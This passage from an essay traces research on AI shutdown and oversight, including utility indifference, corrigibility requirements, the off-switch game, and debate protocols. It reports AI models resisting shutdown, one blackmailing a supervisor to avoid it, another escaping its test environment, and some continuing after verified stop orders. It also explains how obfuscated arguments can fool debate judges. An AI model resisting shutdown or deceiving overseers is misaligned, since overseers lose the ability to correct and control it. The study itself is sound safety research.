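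Funding decisions could provide a fairer comparison. One could look at proposals for tools that a funder narrowly rejected, and check how often another team built something equivalent, and when. It would also help to know how often a team abandoned a nearly finished tool because a competitor had just released a similar one.

The same question applies to maintenance. When a maintainer leaves or the money runs out, either somebody takes over or the tool decays. Furman and Stern studied three collections that the American Type Culture Collection had taken over. They chose them because of those transfers, so their sample excludes collections that nobody rescued and can't show how easy it is to find a replacement.

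## Corrigibility: from an old worry to theorems and tests

Looking for replacements is easier in a single line of research, where one can check who published what and when. Research on shutdown is a convenient case because it is fairly small and includes all three kinds of contribution.

### What people noticed, and when

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing considered what would happen if machines came to think better than people. He suggested that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he thought humanity should still feel humbled. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that a machine might act too fast for anyone to step in, so people had better be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted.

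The machine has no reason to interfere with its own switch in either remark. Omohundro described such a reason in 2008, using the example of a chess robot. A machine with a reason to interfere is a harder problem than Wiener's, since extra time doesn't help people if the machine uses it to disable the switch.

Soares and colleagues cite a 2008 chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky and a 2012 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the general point that almost any utility-maximizing agent has a reason to protect its goals from change.

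### A detonator that the AI doesn't care about

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first hint of betrayal. This threat doesn't make the AI safe, because the AI can take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

He proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off. If it then betrayed people, it would most likely leave the explosives alone, because a plan that ignores them is simpler. The direct way to make it indifferent is to set the utility of being blown up equal to the utility of successful betrayal. But that requires knowing the utility of betrayal, and anyone who knew it could just set it to zero.

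Armstrong avoided this problem with a correction that doesn't require understanding what the AI values. Suppose the explosives will almost certainly go off if a chance event has one result, but not if it has the other. For each possible history up to the event, the designer compares the AI's average utility after each result and adds the difference to the utility of every outcome that follows the result that sets them off. If the AI expects a utility of 100 when it survives and 3 when it doesn't, each of those outcomes gains 97. Armstrong proved that the likelihood of an explosion then has no effect on the AI's decisions before the event.

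He wanted the event to be something like a quantum measurement, because an AI that could predict a coin toss might have to divide zero by zero to calculate the correction. He also warned that an AI that rewrites itself might undermine the scheme, for example by valuing betrayal more highly in situations the event doesn't cover.

*Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that covered AI alignment, calls this the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem. It credits the report with inventing a clearly defined problem but not with solving it. After 2010, people could check whether a utility function was indifferent to a given event, but they still had no list of what else a safe agent would need to do.

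### How large the reward for shutting down should be

That list comes from *Corrigibility*, which MIRI released on 18 October 2014 and a workshop published the following January. Armstrong wrote it with three co-authors. The agent must shut down on command (1), neither prevent (2) nor cause (3) the button press, build only successors that also obey (4), and otherwise pursue its normal goals (5).

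In the model, the agent's first action affects how likely the programmers are to press the button. The agent's reward for shutting down can therefore be too low or too high, and the model gives the exact boundaries.

Suppose the agent can choose between three first actions:

- The default action has a normal value of 10, which the agent gets if nobody presses the button. The chance of a press is 50%.
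- Resisting costs the agent 1, so its normal value is 9, but it cuts the chance of a press to 10%.
- Seeking shutdown also has a normal value of 9, and it raises the chance of a press to 90%.

Let r be the reward for shutting down. The agent's expected utility is then:

- 0.5 × 10 + 0.5r = 5 + 0.5r for the default action
- 0.9 × 9 + 0.1r = 8.1 + 0.1r for resisting
- 0.1 × 9 + 0.9r = 0.9 + 0.9r for seeking shutdown

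Resisting beats the default when 8.1 + 0.1r is more than 5 + 0.5r, or when r is below 7.75. Seeking shutdown beats the default when r is above 10.25.

| Shutdown reward (r) | Default | Resist | Seek shutdown | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 | Resist |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Default |
| 12 | 11 | 9.3 | 11.7 | Seek shutdown |

*Corrigibility* proves in Theorems 1 and 2 that boundaries like these always exist. The agent will take any action that makes a press less likely if the reward is low enough, and any action that makes a press more likely if the reward is high enough, even if the action otherwise reduces its utility.

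The safe range depends on how much the agent loses by manipulating its programmers. If it loses 0.1 instead of 1 by either resisting or seeking shutdown, the range shrinks from 7.75–10.25 to 9.775–10.025. A more capable agent can probably influence its programmers at a smaller loss, which leaves them less room for error. As the loss approaches zero, the only safe reward is 10, the amount the agent could get if nobody pressed the button. Soares and colleagues choose this value for the simple model.

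However, a fixed reward of 10 makes the agent indifferent to shutdown only while it expects 10 from its normal work. If the agent wins the lottery, it has much more to lose from shutdown and will resist. If its prospects get worse, it will try to get itself shut down. The indifference design therefore recalculates the reward for each first action. The reward equals the normal utility the agent would expect if the button is not pressed, minus the shutdown utility it would expect if the button is pressed.

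In the example, this makes the default action worth 10 whether or not the programmers press the button, and the other two actions worth 9. The chance of a press no longer affects the comparison, so the agent chooses the default.

### Why an indifferent agent might let the button break

The same correction removes the agent's reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working. Suppose a careful action has a normal value of 10 and a shutdown utility of 0, because it leaves the agent able to shut down properly. A careless action has a normal value of 10.01 but a shutdown utility of −1,000, because it creates machinery that nobody can stop.

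If the programmers press the button after the careful action, the correction adds 10. If they press it after the careless one, the correction adds 1,010.01, so the agent still expects 10.01. It prefers the careless action for a gain of 0.01, and would do so however disastrous the failed shutdown was, because the correction fully offsets the damage.

Arbital attributes this to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, because anything that makes shutdown go worse also increases the compensation. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) add that an indifferent agent has no particular reason to make sure it receives the right instruction.

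To illustrate a second, stranger failure, Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, so that the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Because the agent values an action by what happens when the button isn't pressed, it values building the arm at 10.

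So the agent arranges its own shutdown after bad luck, which violates requirement 3. It would also dismantle anything that would shut it down after good luck, which violates requirement 2. An agent that couldn't reach its shutdown button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that the programmers would press the button.

The authors thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed causal indifference, in which the agent evaluates its actions as though something outside the situation had set the instruction. According to Carey and Everitt, this gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building successors that won't obey, but no reason to keep the human properly informed.

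Soares and colleagues also rejected the more obvious approach of penalizing deception and interference with the button, because an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers will look for ways the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, to compete with the heating coil.

### How independent the next formal work was

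If somebody else was about to formalize the shutdown problem in 2014, their work should have appeared soon afterwards. Two candidates date from 2016.

In the first, Orseau and Armstrong studied whether learning agents come to avoid interruptions. According to Arbital, the answer depends on how an agent values the situations it passes through. Suppose a room leads to a reward of 50, but people stop the agent there half the time. An agent using a method called SARSA learns from what actually happens, so it values the room at about 25 and may start to avoid it. An agent using Q-learning values the room by the best next step available, so it still values the room at 50. SARSA needs only a small change to do the same.

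Arbital attributes this success to the fact that a Q-learning agent can't represent the possibility that somebody will interrupt it, though a more general intelligence probably could. Orseau and Armstrong also assumed that their agents couldn't modify themselves, so their result doesn't cover requirement 4.

This work is weak evidence that someone else would have made the same contribution, because Armstrong had already helped to write *Corrigibility*. Carey and Everitt also describe interruptibility as a variant of his earlier idea, adapted to agents that make a sequence of decisions.

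The second candidate, the off-switch game, came from Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, none of whom had worked on *Corrigibility*. Their robot tries to do what a human wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. Waiting has an expected value of 6 if the human switches the robot off only when the action would be bad, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone.

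Carey and Everitt note that this approach meets all the informal criteria for corrigibility in some toy problems. But it can fail if the human makes mistakes. In the example, a human who switches the robot off at random half the time reduces the value of waiting to 1, so the robot does better by acting. It can also fail if the robot starts with badly mistaken beliefs about what people want.

Soares and colleagues had raised a similar objection before the game appeared, arguing that uncertainty about the details of a goal doesn't help if the goal itself is wrong. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximize people's internal satisfaction and leave it uncertain about what satisfies them. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

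The off-switch game is a better candidate for a substitute because it came from a separate group and took a different approach. But it appeared two years after *Corrigibility*, when the problem was already public, so its date doesn't show that the group would have posed the problem on its own. It also answers a narrower question, since it shows when one kind of robot defers to people but doesn't say what every solution must achieve.

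The two approaches also reflect a disagreement about what to formalize. A commenter on Arbital argued that corrigibility should follow from some kind of intellectual humility that nobody yet understands, and that indifference treats only the symptoms of lacking it. The commenter also thought many mainstream AI researchers would be more sympathetic to research on humility. *Corrigibility* concedes part of this. Its authors wanted a system that understands it may be flawed, but they were nowhere near able to formalize one.

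### Later versions of the problem

Later researchers kept returning to the 2015 list, but most changed it. Carey and Everitt replaced its language of incentives with conditions on behaviour. Their agent must shut down when a human asks it to, and must ensure that the human asks whenever carrying on would be worse. They added a third condition, that shutting down must never leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline, because otherwise an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. They proved that an agent that meets all three conditions doesn't harm the human on average, but such an agent needs constant supervision.

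*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how the philosopher Elliott Thornley restated the problem in 2024. Thornley's agent must shut down when somebody presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue goals competently. His version no longer lists successors separately. Instead of a utility function, he assumes only that the agent has preferences between possible futures and that these preferences satisfy six conditions. One condition is that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.

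Thornley proved that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects from staying on, and to cause the press if it prefers what it expects from shutdown. The theorem is more general than the ones in *Corrigibility*. To avoid both outcomes, designers must break one of the six conditions or build an agent that has no preference between staying on and shutting down.

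Thornley and his colleagues have tried the second option. They train agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length, so that running longer is never a reason to choose one future over another. An agent choosing between a short run and a long one should pick at random. When there are two possible lengths, the score for randomness ranges from 0 to 1. An agent that chooses each length half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer run 90% of the time scores about 0.47. The researchers score usefulness separately, by how well the agent does given the length it gets.

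Thorstad objects that this can make agents much less useful. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent takes the 100, while a neutral one chooses between the runs at random and averages about 50, even though it collects as many coins as it can in each run. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because an agent that delays shutdown to collect more coins is doing what the training should prevent. But people may sometimes want the agent to keep going, and choosing at random loses coins in those cases too.

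In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) keeps all five requirements and gives up the single reward instead. He proves that no single reward can satisfy them in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can shut itself down for a reward of zero, tamper with its reward to make it permanently high, or reach disasters to which its reward function wrongly assigns positive value.

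Nayebi's agent has five separate rewards, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that the task can't outweigh safety. For example, if deference is worth plus or minus 10 and the task at most plus or minus 1, an agent that acts without waiting for the human loses 20 on deference and can gain at most 2 on the task.

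Nayebi proves that, in a single-step game, such an agent meets every requirement except the one on successors. He extends the guarantee to longer periods and to agents that create others. If training reproduces the rewards with small errors, the chance of a violation stays small. The guarantee still depends on the rewards, though, and he says the remaining difficulty is learning them accurately. If an agent found behaviour that the deference reward wrongly scored as deferential, the old worry about penalties would return.

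Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, which he first released in October 2025, extended the problem from shutdown to any change of goals that people request through an approved channel. He gives a recipe for modifying almost any goal:

1. Let the agent refuse changes at no cost, so that it has no reason to spend effort on preventing them in other ways.
2. Reward each action by what the original goal predicts it would achieve if the agent refused.
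3. Add a small bonus for accepting changes.
4. Make the agent care only about its immediate reward, so that it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

The off-switch gridworld from 2017 shows how this works. Suppose its agent could refuse to be stopped. Going directly to the goal would score 42 with refusal and an average of −29 without it. Taking the detour to disable the switch would score 38 either way, so an ordinary agent would go directly and refuse. Under the recipe, with a bonus of 1, going directly scores 42 with refusal and 43 without, and the detour scores 38 with refusal and 39 without. The agent now does best by going directly and accepting being stopped, which is what the designers want.

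Hudson claims that the recipe meets four of the five requirements, with an extension for successors, and doesn't reduce performance. The performance claim assumes that an action has the same results whatever the goals of the agent taking it. The recipe doesn't strictly discourage blocking changes when doing so has no downside for the agent, so the people who build the update channel have to give tampering at least a slight downside. The recipe also depends on predictions of how well the original goal would be met if a change were refused, and these may be hard to get right outside a gridworld.

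Thorstad made a different kind of change by asking whether the problem supports fears of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. He argues that, for this question, an agent needs to obey shutdown requests only when its actions would otherwise lead to such a catastrophe. He also drops the requirement that an agent must not cause itself to be shut down, since it might be good for a dangerous agent to encourage its own shutdown.

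Thorstad thinks Thornley's theorem leaves out what an agent learns from a request to shut down. Suppose an agent values its work at 10 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If it thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, it does better to carry on. If an urgent request to shut down raises its estimate to 1 in 10, carrying on is worth −91, and it should shut down. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when asked.

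He has a similar complaint about a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which treats every reward function that fits an agent's training as equally likely. On that assumption, an agent trained not to steal goats or garden snakes has at most an even chance of leaving an albino snake alone, but current models generalize much better than that.

These are good reasons not to read the theorems as forecasts. But the reply about requests works only if the agent already counts the catastrophe as bad or cares about respecting what people ask. Thorstad acknowledges this and says his opponents need to show that agents will lack such concerns. However, an off switch is most useful when the designers got the agent's goals wrong. The agent that drugs people to satisfy them could understand a request and still expect to do better by ignoring it.

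### From gridworlds to language models

The first shared test environment for this problem, the off-switch gridworld, came out in 2017, three years after the five requirements. Hudson tested his recipe in similar grids, and Thornley's group trained its neutral agents in them. But a gridworld agent has no information about people or computers outside its grid, so these results are weak evidence of how a language model will respond to a shutdown request.

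Language models eventually made more direct tests possible. Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a broader experiment, first circulated in 2025 and published in 2026. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88–95% of runs.

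Instructing the models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown mattered even if it interfered with the task reduced its rate to 67%, and telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced the rate to 2%.

Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the models might have misunderstood what to do. When the researchers explained how the shutdown worked, resistance disappeared in the three models they tested. It also disappeared when they gave a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace the model. Thorstad adds that the experiment covered a single harmless task and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model.

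This makes it doubtful that self-preservation explains the result. The result still matters, because an operator may need to stop an agent before there is time to find the wording that works.

The number of settings is harder to fix with better wording. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) released a tool that can turn any recording of an agent's work into a shutdown test. The tool cuts the recording at a chosen point, inserts a request to stop and asks a model to continue. The model can stop, which is the only response that counts as compliance, or it can postpone, refuse or check a digital signature that shows whether the request came from a trusted operator.

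They tested seven models on 150 recordings from SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with coding agents). They tried six kinds of request at ten positions in each recording, which made 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

The signature check made a large difference. The researchers also ran a smaller experiment without it, and another in which they hid unauthorized requests to stop in files that the agents read during their work. In the second experiment, the agent should have carried on. On Terminal-Bench, the results were:

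| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no signature check | Stopped for an unauthorized request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

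If a request has no signature, a model that ignores it may be resisting its operator or sensibly ignoring a stranger. Fable 5 looks poor in the middle column, but it almost never obeyed an unauthorized request, and it always complied on Terminal-Bench when it could verify the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks good there, but almost anyone who could plant a file could have stopped it. The five requirements don't cover this problem, because in the 2015 model only the programmers are supposed to press the button.

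On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came from models carrying on after they had confirmed that the request was genuine. Models often wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to finish quickly. On SWE-bench, about half of the failures came with no explanation.

The failure rate also depended on when the request came, but the pattern differed between benchmarks. On SWE-bench, it rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end. On Terminal-Bench it peaked around the middle, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed. A test that uses one task and interrupts the model at one point could therefore give a misleading failure rate.

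Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was 0.948 for SWE-bench and 0.975 for Terminal-Bench but only 0.788 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.807 for transcripts of real use. This is a good reason to build tests from real conversations, though the models under test may detect signs of a test that the two judging models miss.

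These rates are far lower than the 88–95% in the maths experiment, but the two aren't comparable, because Biyani and colleagues used newer models, ordered them directly to stop, and in their main tests gave them a way to confirm the order. They also measured only requirement 1, so an agent that talked its operator out of ever sending a request would get a perfect score. GPT-5.6 Sol complied almost every time in these tests, yet it was one of the models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026.

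### Which stages had substitutes

Omohundro's argument came 57 years after Turing's remark. It needed little more than expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published in 1944, so a lack of mathematics doesn't explain the delay. Yudkowsky made a closely related point in the same year as Omohundro, and Bostrom did so four years later. As with Mendel's laws, the discovery had probably become more likely by the time somebody made it, perhaps because more people had started to take very capable machines seriously. The long gap therefore probably doesn't mean that few other people could have made the argument by then. If Omohundro had said nothing in 2008, the field would probably have had a usable version of it by 2012 at the latest, though this estimate is less secure if the three influenced one another.

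The tests of language models were the most obviously replaceable contribution. Eight years passed between the gridworlds and the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, but for most of that time no language model could act well enough to test. Biyani and colleagues count ten studies of shutdown resistance and related failures between 2024 and 2026, after some models had become capable enough. If any one of these teams had done something else, the field would still have learned within about a year that some models resist shutdown, though it might have waited longer for a test with a signature check. It is harder to judge whether someone else would have built the gridworlds, because after 2017 anybody who wanted a simple environment could download one instead of building their own.

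Formalization had the fewest independent substitutes. Armstrong proposed indifference two years after Omohundro's argument, helped write the five requirements four years later, and worked on interruptibility two years after that. The off-switch game is the only early formal work here from a separate group. If it counts as a substitute for *Corrigibility*, the field would have waited about two years without the paper. If a substitute has to state what any solution must do, including for successors, the later versions can't show how long the wait would have been, because their authors had all read the original list.

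Nayebi and Hudson released solutions to the formalized problem in the same year, using different methods. Each presented his as the first to do what earlier proposals could not.

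## Oversight: judging work that people cannot check

An off switch is only useful if people can tell when to press it. If an AI system does work that its overseers can't judge, they may see nothing wrong until the harm is done. Training the system on their ratings won't fix this, because the ratings contain the overseers' mistakes. Companies already train their products on people's ratings, so they might have run into this problem without help from safety researchers.

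### Two problems with one name

Christiano described the problem in an early blog post, *Scalable AI control*. A user trains an AI system by pressing a reward button whenever it does a task well. If the system is a world-class party planner, the user can't tell a good plan from one that only looks good, and the system learns to produce plans that only look good. Christiano called a control method scalable if it keeps working as AI systems become more capable, and the reward button doesn't. Copying people isn't scalable either, because a car that imitates a human driver will wait a few hundred milliseconds before it responds to brake lights, however good its software is.

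*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used the name "scalable oversight" for a narrower problem. Its example is a cleaning robot that should please a user who has inspected the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn mostly from signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The paper suggested studying agents that see their reward on only a small fraction of their attempts. For example, an agent learning an Atari game might be told its score directly only a few times and otherwise have to rely on the score shown on screen. In a harder version, the agent can change the display without changing the real score.

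In the 2016 problem, a careful inspection gives the right answer, and the only difficulty is the time it takes. At three hours each, inspecting 10,000 attempts would take 30,000 hours, while a method that inspects only 1% of them would take 300. The party planner's user could spend all 30,000 hours on one plan and still misjudge it. Later authors use the same name for both problems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) treats oversight of present systems as a way to save effort and oversight of much more intelligent ones as a matter of safety. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the cost of human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour as separate challenges.

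The two early texts are not independent discoveries. "Concrete Problems", which Christiano co-wrote, says in a footnote that its discussion of rarely seen rewards draws heavily on an informal essay from his AI control blog. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, supported the blog with a grant, so a funder did pay somebody to look for problems that no customer had complained about.

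Companies would have noticed the cost problem almost at once, since they pay the raters. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) describes how Anthropic moved from human feedback to feedback from an AI model following written principles. The move is only weak evidence of independent discovery, because Amodei runs Anthropic.

It is harder to say when companies would have noticed the party planner's problem. Christiano himself guessed that doing nothing would turn out fine, because people would learn to build AI systems that do what they want by the time they could build very capable ones. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports that machine learning researchers commonly expect to solve such problems as they come up. A company could notice the problem by asking experts to check the answers that ordinary raters liked best.

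A company that doesn't ask experts will see its ratings rise as its model gets better at looking right, and may mistake this for progress. By 2021, researchers at OpenAI were training a model to summarise whole books, which a rater can't quickly read. That would make the delay roughly five years, counting from "Concrete Problems". However, Christiano was also an author of the book-summarising work, so without him it might have come later or had a different purpose.

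### Debate on a small tree of claims

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having a second AI system look for flaws that a person would miss. Two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. Each agent tries only to win, and a person decides which one said the most useful true things. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

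Counting prime numbers shows how this could work. There are eight primes from 1 to 20, but an agent called Alice claims there are nine. Her opponent, Bob, makes her divide the claim into smaller ones:

1. Alice says there are four primes from 1 to 10 and five from 11 to 20. Bob challenges the second claim.
2. She says there are two from 11 to 15 and three from 16 to 20. Bob again challenges the second.
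3. She says there is one from 16 to 18 and that 19 and 20 are both prime. Bob challenges 20.
4. The judge sees that 20 is divisible by 2, and Alice loses.

Alice can choose which part of the count to lie about, but if her total is wrong, at least one part must be wrong too. The judge checks some addition and a single number instead of all twenty. If the debaters halve the range each time, a debate about the first billion numbers takes about 30 rounds. If Alice had given the correct total, eight, and divided it correctly, Bob would have had nothing to challenge.

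To find out how far this goes, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The range of questions it can settle depends on how much help it gets:

- On its own, it can answer the questions in a class called P.
- If one agent proposes a solution and the program checks it, it can answer the questions in NP. A completed sudoku, for example, is much easier to check than to produce.
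- If two agents debate, and longer questions can have more rounds, it can answer every question in PSPACE. These are the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

PSPACE is widely believed to be much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the example, Bob has to know how many primes are in each part. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to answer everything in PSPACE.

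The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. Two agents argued about which digit an image showed by revealing pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Because the classifier was the judge, the experiment didn't test whether people can judge debates.

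The mathematics was already known. The proof is two sentences long and relies on a textbook theorem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that complexity theorists had studied a judge with two competing, all-powerful provers in 1981 and again in 1997. Many theorists could have written the proof, but before the mid-2010s few people had a reason to think of the judge as a person training an AI system. The 37 years before 2018 are therefore weak evidence of how long someone else would have taken to make the same contribution afterwards.

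Two related proposals also appeared in 2018. Christiano and Amodei also co-wrote the proposal for amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of an AI assistant. Recursive reward modelling came from Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, none of whom co-wrote the debate paper. They too wanted AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, so somebody would probably have published the general idea within a year even without the debate paper. It is less clear that anyone else would have stated it as a game and proved a theorem about it. Companies wouldn't have needed the theorem to start using AI critics. The theorem mainly gave researchers a list of assumptions to test, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) modelled the game a year later.

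### What happened when people debated

The assumption about unlimited computing power was the one that failed. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems, such as how a ball on a string moves, before a human judge. One debater had to defend a wrong answer.

At first the dishonest debaters won by ordinary means, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. When debaters avoided precise answers, the researchers made them state explicit claims. Some debaters used an ambiguous phrase and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater who doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. (This is easy with AI systems, which anyone running them can copy.)

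The researchers had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither knew where. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no such factor below a number X and none above X. One of the two claims must be false, but an honest opponent who could reliably tell which one could also find the factors. Bob could refute Alice's count of primes only because he could find the wrong part at every step.

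They don't think this trick would fool a careful judge, because the two sides' arguments look so different. The physics arguments were much harder to tell apart. In an argument with 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks a random step has a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw, and must check 950 steps for a 95% chance. The judge can't just reject long arguments, because many honest ones are long. Two honest arguments in the experiments had 20 to 30 claims when only partly written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If 30 independent claims each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 74%.

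Barnes and Christiano concluded that the hope behind the PSPACE result was too optimistic. If the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power.

They claim only modest credit. Irving and others had pointed out years before that debate might fail when perfect play is too hard to compute. The experiments added evidence that people could exploit this weakness often, on ordinary questions, while appearing to debate honestly. In the terms used earlier, the experiments partly demonstrated a predicted failure. But the prediction concerned special cases, and the experiments revealed a fairly general strategy, which is closer to a discovery.

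A company might have taken much longer to notice that a debater can hide one flaw among hundreds of steps, because a debater that wins by confusing the judge still gets a good training score. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that debaters trained through self-play helped judges answer questions about short stories more accurately. A debater can usually support an answer about a story with a few quotations, which leaves little room to hide a flaw in a long argument. So researchers who trained debaters in 2024 could still have missed the problem, four years after Barnes and Christiano found it with human debaters.

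### Two changes to the problem

Theorists responded by changing the requirements for a debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) no longer assumes that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. It requires that the honest debater be able to win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with no computational limit. The paper also treats human judgment as something the judge can consult but nobody can write as a program, and it counts how often the judge consults it.

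In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and a person checks only that step. Someone who wants to train a model to draft contracts could then check only a few sentences of each contract, however long it is. Obfuscation doesn't work because Bob can go through all the steps himself.

People's judgments also vary, so another version uses probabilities. In an example about whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice leaves out a study and estimates a 75% chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, a group of raters examines the study, and Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but with the constants in the published protocol, settling one objection takes around 20 million ratings even when the final answer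 depends on a single judgment. Those constants make the proof work, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer ratings.

The larger problem is that Alice has to write out the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's reasoning can be short while the version a person could follow is too long to produce. Barnes and Christiano had noticed something similar in human experts, who are often justifiably confident of things they couldn't prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. The 2023 paper ends with the question of whether another kind of debate could keep the honest side's work manageable without requiring the full argument.

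Prover-estimator debate (2025) is a partial answer. Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice divides her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely they are to be true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the subclaim she picked, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses points if she is wrong. Bob's estimates also have to be consistent from one round to the next.

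Say Alice defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance. If Alice picks one at random and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. Bob has answered the obfuscated argument without solving it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can always find estimates good enough to keep Alice's expected gains from such challenges close to zero, using more computation than she does but not vastly more. (Their bound on the extra work grows very fast with the number of subclaims. It includes a factor of about 10 billion for ten of them.)

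However, a dishonest Bob can treat a sound argument the same way. He can give each of ten true subclaims a 90% chance of being true and insist that one must be false. Alice then gains only 0.1 when she challenges him. The protocol compensates by increasing the stakes in later rounds, but how well this works depends on how sensitive her argument is to small errors.

The paper measures this sensitivity with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of changing. When two-thirds of studies favour a drug, the claim that most studies favour it has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. When a conclusion needs all of its steps to be right, ρ equals the number of steps. In a debate with three levels of subclaims, honest Alice is guaranteed a payoff of 1/256 if ρ is 4, but only 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. So the protocol works best for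 conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. It tends to reject long chains of reasoning that depend on every step, even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, since the protocol can't distinguish true chains of this kind from false ones.

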